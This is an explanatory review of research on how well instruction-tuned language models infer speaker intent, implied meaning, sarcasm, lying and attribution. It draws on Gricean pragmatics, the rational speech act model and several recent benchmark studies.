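# How reliably instruction-tuned language models infer speaker intent and attribution

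## What is it to infer a speaker's intent, and how does it differ from judging plausibility?

People often ask language models what someone else meant, such as whether a reviewer was joking or whether a seller's message is honest. To answer, the model has to infer the speaker's intent, which is what a speaker or writer wants the audience to believe, feel or do by saying something. It often also has to attribute a claim, text or belief to the person who said, wrote or holds it. Both tasks differ from judging plausibility, which means estimating how likely a statement is to be true, or an event to happen, regardless of who says it and why.

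An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* shows the difference. A truck driver named Don is trying to cross the continental divide in a blizzard. Carla, his dispatcher in sunny Denver, asks about the weather, and Don answers "The weather's lovely." In the original example Don is being ironic, but he could give the same answer in the same blizzard for other reasons. If he wants Carla to think he will arrive on time, and knows that she hasn't seen a forecast, he is lying. If he has just woken up behind the curtains of his cab and thinks the storm has passed, he is sincere but wrong. If Carla asked him what the recorded road report said, he is quoting it, and the claim about the weather isn't his.

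The sentence is false in all four cases. Someone with a weather map could establish this but couldn't tell which case it was. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what Don believes and how he wants Carla to interpret his words.

### Speaker meaning and its neighbours

Most work on the subject starts from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming motorist at night. She intends:

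1. that the motorist believe his own lights are off;
2. that he recognise that she intends this;
3. that his recognising it be part of his reason for the belief.

Someone who plants another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to believe that man is the murderer but wants to hide this intention, so planting the handkerchief doesn't mean anything in Grice's sense. The third condition separates showing from telling. A photograph of his wife with her lover would convince a man of the affair even if he found it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to tell him something.

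The definition doesn't require what the speaker means to be true. In Grice's example, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor has made a mistake.

The definition has well-known problem cases. In one from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a student tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815. The student clearly means it, but can't be trying to make the examiner believe it, because the examiner already does. Philosophers have proposed various revisions to the definition.

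Speakers often mean more than their words state. When Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies "I have to work," he infers that she isn't going, although she hasn't said so. Meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it, and that the listener must infer, is called implicature. Grice (1975) argues in *Logic and Conversation* that the listener works it out from the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, background knowledge, and an assumption that the speaker is cooperating, so a reply that seems irrelevant must have a point. Barb could cancel the implicature by adding that she might be able to leave work early.

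Sarcasm and lying look alike in writing because in both the speaker says something they don't believe. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes sarcasm as a form of irony in which the speaker uses a gap between literal and intended meaning to express distance from a proposition, often with contempt. In Grice's own example of irony, a man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about the betrayal. The remark works because everyone can see that he doesn't believe it. A liar also breaks the rule against saying what you believe to be false, but hopes that nobody notices.

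The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying. A speaker lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement needn't be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is elsewhere, but the guards find him in the cemetery.

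People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary does not lie on the traditional definition, and if she deceives John, she does so by implicature. Parts of the definition are still disputed. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* treats it as widely accepted that a liar asserts something he or she disbelieves, but as open whether the assertion must also be false or be intended to deceive.

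A speaker's motive is also distinct from what the speaker means. Grice argued that when a speaker gives a man information to get him to do something, what the speaker wants him to do is not part of the utterance's meaning, because the meaning depends only on the speaker's primary intention. So when Don lies, he means that the weather is lovely, but his motive might be to keep Carla from giving his next job to somebody else. Speaker intent covers both meaning and motive, and a reader can get one right while missing the other. For example, a reader can understand every sentence of a product review without suspecting that the manufacturer paid for it.

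### Plausibility as evidence

Plausibility can still be evidence of intent. The *Implicature* entry notes that a remark's obvious falsity is a typical clue that the speaker isn't being literal, and Carla would rely on that clue if she had seen the forecast. Grice thought that listeners presume a speaker means what people normally mean by the words, and that in doubtful cases they ask which intention would fit the speaker's evident purposes. For example, if a man shouts for a "pump" at a fire, listeners would infer that he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

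Inferring a speaker's intent means judging how likely a person with particular beliefs and aims would be to say something. The plausibility of the statement, or how likely it is to be true, is only one input to that judgement. Someone who mistakenly considers only plausibility will often still be right about intent in ordinary conversation, since people believe many true things and usually say what they believe. A test therefore has to include cases such as an honest speaker with a false belief or a dishonest one who states a fact, because a reader who checks only the facts will misjudge both.

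### Three kinds of attribution

"Whose claim is this?" can mean who said it. If Don tells Carla that the road report called the weather lovely, the report made the claim and Don only passed it on. The question can also mean who wrote a text, whether or not the text names its author. Or it can mean who believes the claim. In a story, Carla may think the pass is clear while the reader knows it is under snow. To predict what she will do next, the reader has to keep her belief separate from the facts.

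The person who utters a statement has usually also composed it and believes it, which makes these roles easy to confuse. *Meaning and Communication* gives the case of a station employee who reads a list of departures over a loudspeaker without caring whether any passenger believes it. Somebody else may well have drawn up the timetable, and the announcement alone is poor evidence of what either of them believes about the London train. A more familiar case is an actor, who is normally not lying when speaking an untrue line on stage.

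### Where the right answers come from

To score how well a model infers intent, researchers need a correct answer for each item. Intent isn't visible in the text, so they have to get that answer from another source.

One way to find out what a writer meant is to ask. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it so that it wasn't. A record of what the writer says they meant is an author label, while a record of what outside readers took the writer to mean is an observer label. Oprea and Magdy also collected observer labels, using the majority verdict of three annotators per tweet. They matched the annotators on gender and country because earlier work had found that these affect what people count as sarcasm.

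The annotators' labels often differed from the tweet authors' own, and scored against them the annotators reached an F-score of 0.616. (The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sarcastic tweets that the annotators caught with the share of their "sarcastic" labels that were right.) Hashtags are not a reliable sign of intent either. In an older dataset that Oprea and Magdy re-examined, annotators who saw the tweets without their hashtags labeled 58% of the tweets originally tagged as sarcastic as non-sarcastic. Some of this disagreement comes from annotators missing the sarcasm, and some probably comes from the hashtags, since people also write things like "#sarcasm annoys me!"

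An author and an observer can disagree without either being wrong, because the author label records what the author tried to communicate and the observer label records what the observer understood. Which label matters depends on the use. Oprea and Magdy suggest that a system for mining opinions needs the author's intention, while one for detecting hate speech also has to consider how different audiences might interpret a post.

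Author labels also have weaknesses. Grice noticed that when philosophers are asked what an unclear passage they wrote meant, the answer may be "more like a decision" than a memory. Beliefs can also change while people write. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, had people argue for claims and labelled an argument deceptive if its author didn't believe the claim. In the first round, they asked about belief only afterwards. In later rounds they asked beforehand as well, because they worried that some participants might have talked themselves into their assigned position.

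A third source is the designer of the test. Whoever invents a story can stipulate that a character is lying, and in some games the rules fix who is bluffing. This gives clear answers, but only about invented speakers. The designer's answer can still be contestable, because an implicature may have several reasonable readings, and Grice thought that many are indeterminate. For *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write pairs of replies to the same remark, along with an explanation of what each speaker meant to achieve. Asked about going to the gym, for instance, one colleague admits to having slacked off lately and the other replies "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Three of the researchers then checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. The correct answer in that dataset is therefore a model's explanation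 that three trained readers accepted, with no real speaker to confirm it.

### What "reliable" could mean

Whether a model counts as reliable depends on whether its answers are compared with readers' labels or with the writer's own. On the tweets above, a model that always reproduced the annotators' majority verdict would agree perfectly with human readers but score only 0.616 against the writers' labels. Agreement with readers is the natural standard when the writer wants ordinary readers to understand, but it is a poor one for lies, because the writer is trying to mislead them.

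Consistency is a separate requirement. The verdict should stay the same when somebody rewords the question without changing its substance. Models can fail badly at this. Those that Velutharambath and colleagues tested leaned towards calling texts honest when given a simple prompt, but smaller models leaned the other way when asked to reason step by step before answering. Consistency is worth little by itself, however. The full set of tweets contains 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would be perfectly consistent and right 83% of the time without ever detecting sarcasm.

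### Training, and the hypothesis under test

Chat models typically go through three stages of training, which Yu and colleagues summarise. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict text from a very large collection of writing, with lies, jokes and encyclopedia entries all treated the same way. Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) continues the training on example requests paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a question instead of continuing it. Preference training then pushes the model towards answers preferred by people, or by a grading model used in their place. In the older approach, developers train a separate reward model to score answers, then train the chat model to score well. A newer approach, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

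Velutharambath and colleagues proposed that this later training leaves models badly suited to detecting deception. Models "optimized for alignment and helpfulness", they suggested, "may rely heavily on factual plausibility" when they should assess the author's intent, and so call too many texts honest. This could happen if raters repeatedly reward factually correct answers, since a model might then judge whether a text is honest by whether it is correct.

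The proposal combines a claim about what models do with a claim about why they do it, and these need different evidence. The most informative tests of the behaviour vary one thing at a time. It supports the proposal if verdicts change with the truth of a statement while the speaker's honesty stays fixed, and it counts against the proposal if verdicts correctly follow changes in what the speaker knows or wants while the statement stays fixed. A low score alone is weak evidence, because a model might lean towards "honest" whatever the facts, or the text might contain no trace of the author's intent. In the first case, the model would also judge sincere but false statements honest. In the second, human readers should fail as well.

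Finding the cause requires comparing a base model with tuned versions of the same model. If alignment training is the cause, tuning should make models worse at inferring intent, or at least more dependent on plausibility. If they improve at each stage of tuning, alignment training is probably not the cause, although a reliance on plausibility could still come from pretraining, which Velutharambath and colleagues also mention as a source of bias towards factual accuracy. The comparison is difficult because base models often respond erratically to direct questions. Yu and colleagues used a special prompt template to get usable answers from theirs. A base model may therefore score badly because it failed to follow the question, even if it could infer the speaker's intent.

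## Do models recover what speakers imply but do not say?

In an example from Kang's *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (2026), a student with a lot of homework says "I've done some of it." Most listeners conclude that she hasn't finished. Her words don't state this, because someone who has done all of her homework has also done some of it. The listener gets there in steps:

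1. The student could have said "all of it", which is just as short and more informative.
2. Speakers normally give as much information as the conversation needs. Grice called this the maxim of quantity. (His other maxims ask speakers to be truthful, relevant and clear.)
3. She knows how much she has done, so she didn't pick the weaker word out of ignorance.
4. The likeliest reason for avoiding "all" is that it would have been false.

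She could cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of it", just as Barb could cancel hers. Listeners draw the inference by comparing what she said with what she would have said if the facts had been different.

### The arithmetic of "some"

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, quantifies that comparison. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with three parts. Here u is an utterance, w is a possible state of the world, and P(w) is how likely w is beforehand.

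- A literal listener only rules out worlds in which the utterance is false: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise.
- A speaker favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right world: S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^α.
- A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each set of values needs rescaling to add up to 1. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most informative utterance.

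Suppose the student has done either all of her homework or only part of it, with equal probability, and can say "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that she has finished. "Some" is true either way, so a literal listener who hears it still gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. With α = 1, a student who has finished gives "some" a weight of 0.5 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" a third of the time. A student who has done only part can't truthfully say "all", so she always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore raises the probability of "not all" from 0.5 to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. With α = 2, it would rise to 0.83, because a student who had finished would say "some" less often.

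Plausibility enters this model through P(w). If the listener knows that this student nearly always finishes, and so starts out 90% sure that she has, hearing "some" raises the listener's belief in "not all" only from 0.1 to 0.19. The listener still thinks she has probably finished, but has taken her choice of words into account. A listener who relied on plausibility alone would stay at 0.1.

### From short stories to sitcoms

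Models can recover the simplest implied meanings. Kang gave 20 people and two small chat models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a choice between two interpretations of each remark. The people and both models always chose correctly when "some" implied "not all", but this is weak evidence because there were only three such items and Kang's prompt explained the difference between literal and implied meaning. The models did worse when the only clue was roundabout phrasing, such as "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board", which Kang took to imply that she didn't paint it. Across all the implied meanings, people scored 90%, GPT-4o-mini 81% and Gemini 67%.

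Much of the recent work builds on a broader test from Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023), *A Fine-Grained Comparison of Pragmatic Language Understanding in Humans and Language Models*. The test uses short stories covering seven phenomena, including indirect requests, metaphor and polite deceit, and most questions ask the model to choose the best interpretation of a character's remark. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) report in *PILAPS* that the models of the time trailed people most on humour, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. The newest models interpret nearly all of the stories correctly. When Cao and colleagues reused 165 of them, Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97%, though it may have seen some of them in training because they have been public for years.

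Cao and colleagues tested whether such scores carry over to longer conversations and to Mandarin. Their test has 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin. They adapted most of the Mandarin items from English ones, replacing names, places and idioms that would have sounded foreign if translated directly. They took the longer dialogues separately from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese *My Own Swordsman*, and gave these dialogues to ten native speakers of each language.

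All eight models did worse on the sitcom dialogues than on short stories about the same phenomena. In English, their average fell from about 65% to 50%. On English remarks that break a conversational maxim, people scored 79%, Gemini-3.5-Flash 87%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65% and Llama-3.3-70B 47%. Gemini scored higher than native speakers on five of the six combinations of language and phenomenon, and one point lower on the sixth. Its lead is hard to interpret because a model that had memorized the scripts would have an advantage. Cao and colleagues renamed the characters and condensed the scenes but kept the dialogue, and they counted the show's own punchline as the correct ending to a joke. People picked that punchline only 66% of the time.

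The three Llama models, which had relatively little non-English training data, scored 11 to 15 points lower in Mandarin than in English, while Gemini scored about 93% in both. DeepSeek and the two larger Qwen models, all from Chinese developers, did better in Mandarin. The Llama models' lower Mandarin scores suggest that recovering an implied meaning depends heavily on knowing the idioms and customs behind it, as well as on a general ability to reason about speakers.

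When models were wrong, they tended to take the speaker's words literally. Literal readings made up a smaller share of people's errors in all six comparisons. On Mandarin remarks that break a conversational maxim, for instance, 36% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 3 of people's 18 errors (17%).

### The same question in different situations

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, come closer to varying one thing at a time by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing only the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it implies that she hasn't done her own. The model reads the situation and picks what the speaker is implying from five options. Three of the wrong options would fit the same question in other situations, and another is its literal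 meaning.

GPT-4o wrote most of the questions and situations, but human annotators chose the answers, and Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators picked the same comment. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, and the other eleven models scored between 45% and 65% with a plain prompt. People averaged 88%.

The gap on the hard items overstates how far models are behind people. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, and the four-of-five rule guarantees that people agree with each other. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o reached 82%. Scores this far above the 20% expected from guessing also show that models do more than judge whether statements are likely to be true. A question is neither true nor false, so that judgment alone would give a model no basis for an answer. Models might still succeed by matching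 comments to scenes without much regard to the speaker.

The errors in DRInQ look quite different from those in PILAPS. In DRInQ, models often read too much into a remark. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent with a "sheepish" expression asks a child to turn the volume down, and the model read the request as an apology for ignoring the child's taste in music.

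Part of the difference comes from the answer options. A model that errs in DRInQ will usually choose an over-reading because most of the wrong options are over-readings. But in both tests, people saw the same options as the models and chose differently, so the options can't fully explain the difference. Models seem more prone than people both to missing an implied meaning and to inventing one, depending on which mistake the test allows.

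### When people disagree about the answer

Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) report the lowest scores, in *CEI*. They wrote 300 scenes set at work, at home, among friends and in shops or similar places, each ending in an ambiguous remark. In one, a sibling who keeps skipping their turn to cook is about to go out, and the speaker says "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." The model has to choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. The best of seven models got 25% right, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

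Chun and colleagues compare this with 54% for people, but that figure is the share of scenes on which exactly two of the three annotators agreed, not an accuracy. On average, an annotator matched the final answer 61% of the time, and even this overstates human accuracy, because the annotator's own vote helped decide the answer. For the dinner remark, the three annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy, and an adjudicator settled on sadness.

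CEI also tests how models label emotions, which is narrower than speaker intent. A model could understand that the speaker resents cooking again and wants the sibling to feel guilty, and still be marked wrong for answering "anger". Chun and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as wrong, including 37% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came last. The low scores suggest that models label emotions differently from these annotators, who were all undergraduates at one college, but they are much weaker evidence that models misunderstand what speakers are trying to do.

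### What a list of answers can hide

Arai and Ren point out that multiple choice is easy to score and shows which wrong reading a model chose. But a list of readings also helps the model, because it suggests that there may be an implied meaning to find and includes the right answer, which nobody supplies in a real conversation. The list can also leave out sensible answers. Kang concedes that the remark about Carolyn has a third reading, on which she could paint the board and the speaker doesn't know whether she did. The test offered only "she did" and "she didn't".

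Qiu and colleagues avoid a list of answer options by using the party game Wavelength. One player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The other player guesses the number, so the correct answer is what the clue-giver was trying to communicate. For 70 on the scale from hot to cold, the chosen human clue was "Early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.

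One study compared 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues with guesses from 13 models. The largest model in each family came close to human accuracy, and the guesses of the best of these correlated with the human averages at above 0.9. Small models did clearly worse. Where people's guesses were spread out, however, repeated guesses from even a strong model clustered tightly. A model's best guess about what a speaker meant can therefore be good but far too confident.

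### A speaker who means only the words

An implicature can also fail because some speakers leave things out by accident. A listener who notices this should stop inferring the missing details. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) had models build with coloured blocks on a grid to test whether they do this.

An instruction might be "Stack three blue blocks in front of the existing blue blocks. Then stack two blocks to the left of the tower you just built." It doesn't give the colour of the last two blocks, but most people would make them blue by default, to match the tower. Two speakers each give 20 instructions, 8 of them complete and 12 missing a colour or number. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the default gives the right answer. Literal Lisa leaves details out carelessly, and the default is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions.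 After each attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker had in mind, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each build. In the second, they could ask one question per instruction instead. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
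| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the default with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Followed the default with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Drop in confidence with Lisa | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia, per 20 instructions | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa, per 20 instructions | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

(The first three rows cover incomplete instructions only.)

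All three models filled the gaps as Pia intended without any examples. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also became less confident with Lisa, but only when her instructions were incomplete, and they still relied on what she did say. This is the right pattern. It is also evidence that models don't respond only to a message's content, because the two speakers gave the same kind of instructions and differed mainly in how far a listener could rely on what they left out. Claude barely adjusted, and Gemini adjusted too much, remaining less confident with Pia if Lisa came first.

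The models made much poorer use of this when they could ask questions. Under the scoring rules, asking gives a higher expected score than guessing whenever the chance of guessing right is below 75%. A builder who understood both speakers would follow the default with Pia and ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction. GPT-5.1, which had shown the largest drop in confidence, never asked Lisa anything. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker, and Claude asked Lisa only one more question than Pia.

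People did adapt. The 40 participants who asked any questions did so for 37% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though they got no answers. The comparison isn't exact, because people lost no points for asking and half of the participants never asked.

One possible explanation is that models have fixed tendencies about when to ask a user for clarification, and that these override what they have learned about a particular speaker. The models' comments afterwards suggest that they also misunderstood the problem. All three described Pia as easier to follow and Lisa as leaving out information more often, although the two left it out equally often. The results may overstate how well current models perform in general, because Bila and colleagues dropped Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 after a pilot in which both reported full confidence whatever the instruction.

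### Do good readers also speak well?

The evidence is mixed on whether models that phrase things tactfully also understand other people's tact. Qiu and colleagues also had models give the clues in Wavelength. Qwen3 32B was good at guessing, but people missed the target by an average of 15.5 points with its clues, compared with 9.0 points with clues from other people. Asked for a clue at 60 on the scale from short to long, it offered "Jeans", which people placed at 84.

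Applying the rational speech act model improved Qwen3's clues. Qwen3 generated 32 candidates and favoured those from which a literal listener would recover the number. This cut people's average miss to 11.9 points, or 11.6 when Qwen3 also reasoned step by step. When Qwen3 guessed instead of people, it missed by 6.8 points with the best of these clues and by 9.9 with human clues, so researchers relying on it as the judge would have wrongly concluded that it gives better clues than people.

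Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared speaking and listening abilities on the same items in up to 14 models. One German task tested the choice between words such as "the" and "a" when one suits the context better. For example, people say "the sun" because there is only one. In the speaking version, the model filled in the word, and in the listening version, it judged whether a finished sentence was appropriate. Many models were much better at judging, Qwen-3-14B by 56 points. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate, respectively, as judges.

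Another task used questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" On one dataset, Mistral-7B challenged the assumption in 2% of its own answers, but correctly judged whether answers had done so over 30% of the time. Guessing among the three available labels would achieve about the same accuracy, so the gap is little evidence that the model is better at judging. The tasks show that skill in one role is a poor guide to skill in the other, and that the weaker role differs between models, but none of them tested implicature directly.

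### Prompts that spell out the reasoning

Telling models how to reason about a speaker's meaning can help them recover it. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and told models to use it to reason. On 520 of the story questions behind Hu and colleagues' test, every model's accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.6 points over the better of two ordinary prompts, and GPT-4o overtook the human score from 2023. A summary of relevance theory, a later account in which listeners look for the most useful interpretation that takes the least effort, worked nearly as well.

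In one question, Samantha calls her fiancé innocent, and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o missed that the father thinks Samantha is wrong about her fiancé, but it answered correctly with the theory prompts.

To test whether any long, scholarly prompt would help, Sato and colleagues also tried prompts about irrelevant theories, such as graph theory, and invented ones, such as "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", in which meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. None of these beat the full summaries of real pragmatic theories. Naming Grice's theory or relevance theory without explaining it also helped most models, but less than the full summaries did. The gain was about 1 to 3 points in the larger models. Naming the invented distance theory often helped more than naming a real one, so the gain from naming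 a theory may depend little on models' knowledge of it.

Elsewhere, prompting mostly helped weaker models. When Arai and Ren told models to consider the question, the situation and the speaker's intent in turn, to read charitably, or to avoid unsupported conclusions, GPT-5-nano's score on the full set rose from 41% to as much as 73%, while larger models' scores hardly changed. On the emotion labels of Chun and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made no difference on average (20.2% against 20.0%), as would be expected if the difficulty lies in the labels.

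In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a prompt to think about the speaker's mental state raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 67% to 71% in English and from 54% to 61% in Mandarin, but slightly lowered the scores of Gemini-3.5-Flash. The prompt also reduced the share of remaining errors that were literal readings, whereas a general instruction to reason step by step slightly increased it. With the mental-state prompt, many of the remaining errors on the short stories were non-literal readings that the speaker did not intend.

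## Can models tell sarcasm from sincerity and from lying?

A sarcastic speaker and a liar can use the same words about the same event. For example, Amy, an opera singer, sings off key in front of a chuckling audience and then says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." She is probably being ironic if she says it to Cathy, who sang with her, and probably lying if she says it to a strict director who might dismiss her for mistakes. Amy knows the remark is false in both cases, but she wants Cathy to notice this and hopes the director won't.

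| | Does Amy believe the remark? | Does she want the listener to believe it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | Yes | Yes |
| Lying | No | Yes |
| Ironic | No | No |

The remark is equally false whether Amy is lying or being ironic, so a model that judged only plausibility would treat the two alike.

### One remark in fourteen situations

*Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) tests models on the opera story and nine others like it. Each story has 14 versions, nearly all ending in exactly the same remark. Five versions vary the outcome, from long applause to booing. Three add surface cues, such as quotation marks around "superb". The other six change what the characters know or have said, or give Amy a reason to lie.

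The stories were given in Chinese to 300 people, who read 14 each, and to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as two of the ten because it ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The people and models all answered five questions about each story.

| Question | People correct | Models correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
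| Does the speaker believe things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener believe it? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to believe it? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Models did better than people on everything except judging irony. This is odd, because knowing what a speaker believes and what she wants her listener to believe should be enough to tell whether she is being ironic. Guo and colleagues conclude that models pick up a speaker's intent but fail to use it when they judge irony.

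Their clearest evidence comes from the lies. Models and people rated how likely Amy was to want her listener to believe her. Models' average rating rose from 0.14 when she spoke to Cathy to 0.91 when she reported to the director, "not wanting to be blamed". People's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. People also became much less inclined to call the remark ironic, while models' irony ratings fell less than half as much (a regression coefficient of about −0.83, against −2.21 for people).

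Guo and colleagues also tested predictions from two theories of irony. According to the echoic theory, an ironic speaker repeats a thought that somebody had, or might have had, to show how wrong it was. Irony should then be easier to recognise if Cathy had confidently predicted "a superb performance" before the show. According to the pretense theory, the speaker pretends to be someone naive enough to mean the remark, and relies on the listener to recognise the pretense. Bob shouldn't be able to do so, because he spent the evening in a nearby bar and doesn't know how the show went.

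People's irony judgements shifted as both theories predict, but models' judgements barely changed. The result for Cathy's prediction means little because models' irony ratings were already too high to rise much. Bob's ignorance is a better test because it should have lowered the ratings, which had plenty of room to fall.

### Too many false alarms

Nearly all of the models' mistakes about irony were false alarms. They caught 99% of the ironic remarks, compared with 87% for people, but they also called 67% to 78% of the other remarks ironic, compared with 38% for people.

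Signal detection theory splits such results into two numbers. If H is the share of ironic remarks that a judge catches and F is the share of other remarks that the judge wrongly calls ironic, then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the judge tells the two kinds apart;
- the criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2, measures how much evidence the judge needs before answering "ironic", and a negative value means a low bar.

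Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. People had a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.41. The models' d′ ranged from 1.62 to 2.07 and their c from −1.34 to −1.64. On these figures, all ten models are better than people at telling irony apart from other remarks, but they say "ironic" too readily.

But a crude rule could produce the same figures. Guo and colleagues counted 80 of the 140 stories as ironic. The totals for the other questions imply that the remaining 60 are 20 stories in which things went well, 20 in which the speaker lies and 20 in which the listener doesn't know what happened. A reader who answered "ironic" whenever things had gone badly would catch all 80 ironic remarks and wrongly flag 40 of the other 60, or 67%. After the usual adjustment for a perfect hit rate, this gives a d′ of 2.07 and a c of −1.46. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest sensitivity,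 has the same scores, so its high d′ isn't evidence that models distinguish irony from lying.

The versions with different outcomes fit the same explanation. Models gave an average irony rating of 0.38 even when the show went smoothly and the audience clapped politely. The rating jumped to 0.93 when Cathy sang one solo off key, and stayed at about that level in the versions where the show went worse. People's ratings climbed gradually, from 0.09 after long applause to 0.85 after booing.

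### Is intent really disconnected from irony?

Guo and colleagues are probably right that models' irony scores mostly track a clash between the remark and the situation. It is less clear that the models can't connect irony with intent, because the prompt may have encouraged this scoring. It defined the irony score only as the probability that the remark was "irony or sarcasm", and added that the score should be consistent with the belief and intent scores if a speaker's literal statement and true attitude differ. They also differ when a speaker lies, so a model could reasonably have taken this as an instruction to score lies as ironic.

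The order of the answers may also have mattered. The prompt listed the irony score first, so a model answering without reasoning would probably have chosen that score before working out what Amy wanted. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.1 showed much the same pattern with and without reasoning. A better test would ask models to choose between "sincere", "ironic" and "lying". Their other answers suggest that they could often do this. If a model answers that Amy doesn't believe the remark but wants the director to, it has described a lie as defined in the table at the start of this section.

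The results count against the proposal that models judge plausibility instead of intent. The remark and the bad performance were the same whether Amy was talking to Cathy or to the director, yet models' ratings of what she wanted shifted in the right direction, and by more than people's did. The phrase "not wanting to be blamed" makes this easy, but models also responded more strongly than people to a version without it. That version still said the director was strict, and lies in real life rarely come with such explicit clues.

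Guo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning and preference training may have made models too likely to label text "ironic". They didn't test any base models, so this explanation is a guess.

### When speakers say what they meant

Amy's intention in the opera story was invented. *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) used real speakers who could report their own intentions. The data came from a corpus built in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024). Participants imagined everyday situations with a friend or colleague called Steve and typed what they would say to him. They rated how sarcastic each reply had been only after finishing all of them, so the question couldn't prompt them to be sarcastic. The corpus has about 7,000 replies, with ratings of sarcasm and annoyance from the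 speaker and from four to six observers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

Speakers and observers sometimes disagreed completely about whether a reply was sarcastic. In one situation, Steve hears that the speaker has a date and asks about the plan. The speaker rated the answer "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig" 6 for sarcasm but only 2 for annoyance, while observers rated it 1 for sarcasm. In another, Steve has lived in Japan and keeps explaining how people eat there. Observers thought the reply "That's cool to hear!" was completely sarcastic and the speaker very annoyed, but the speaker meant it sincerely and wasn't annoyed at all.

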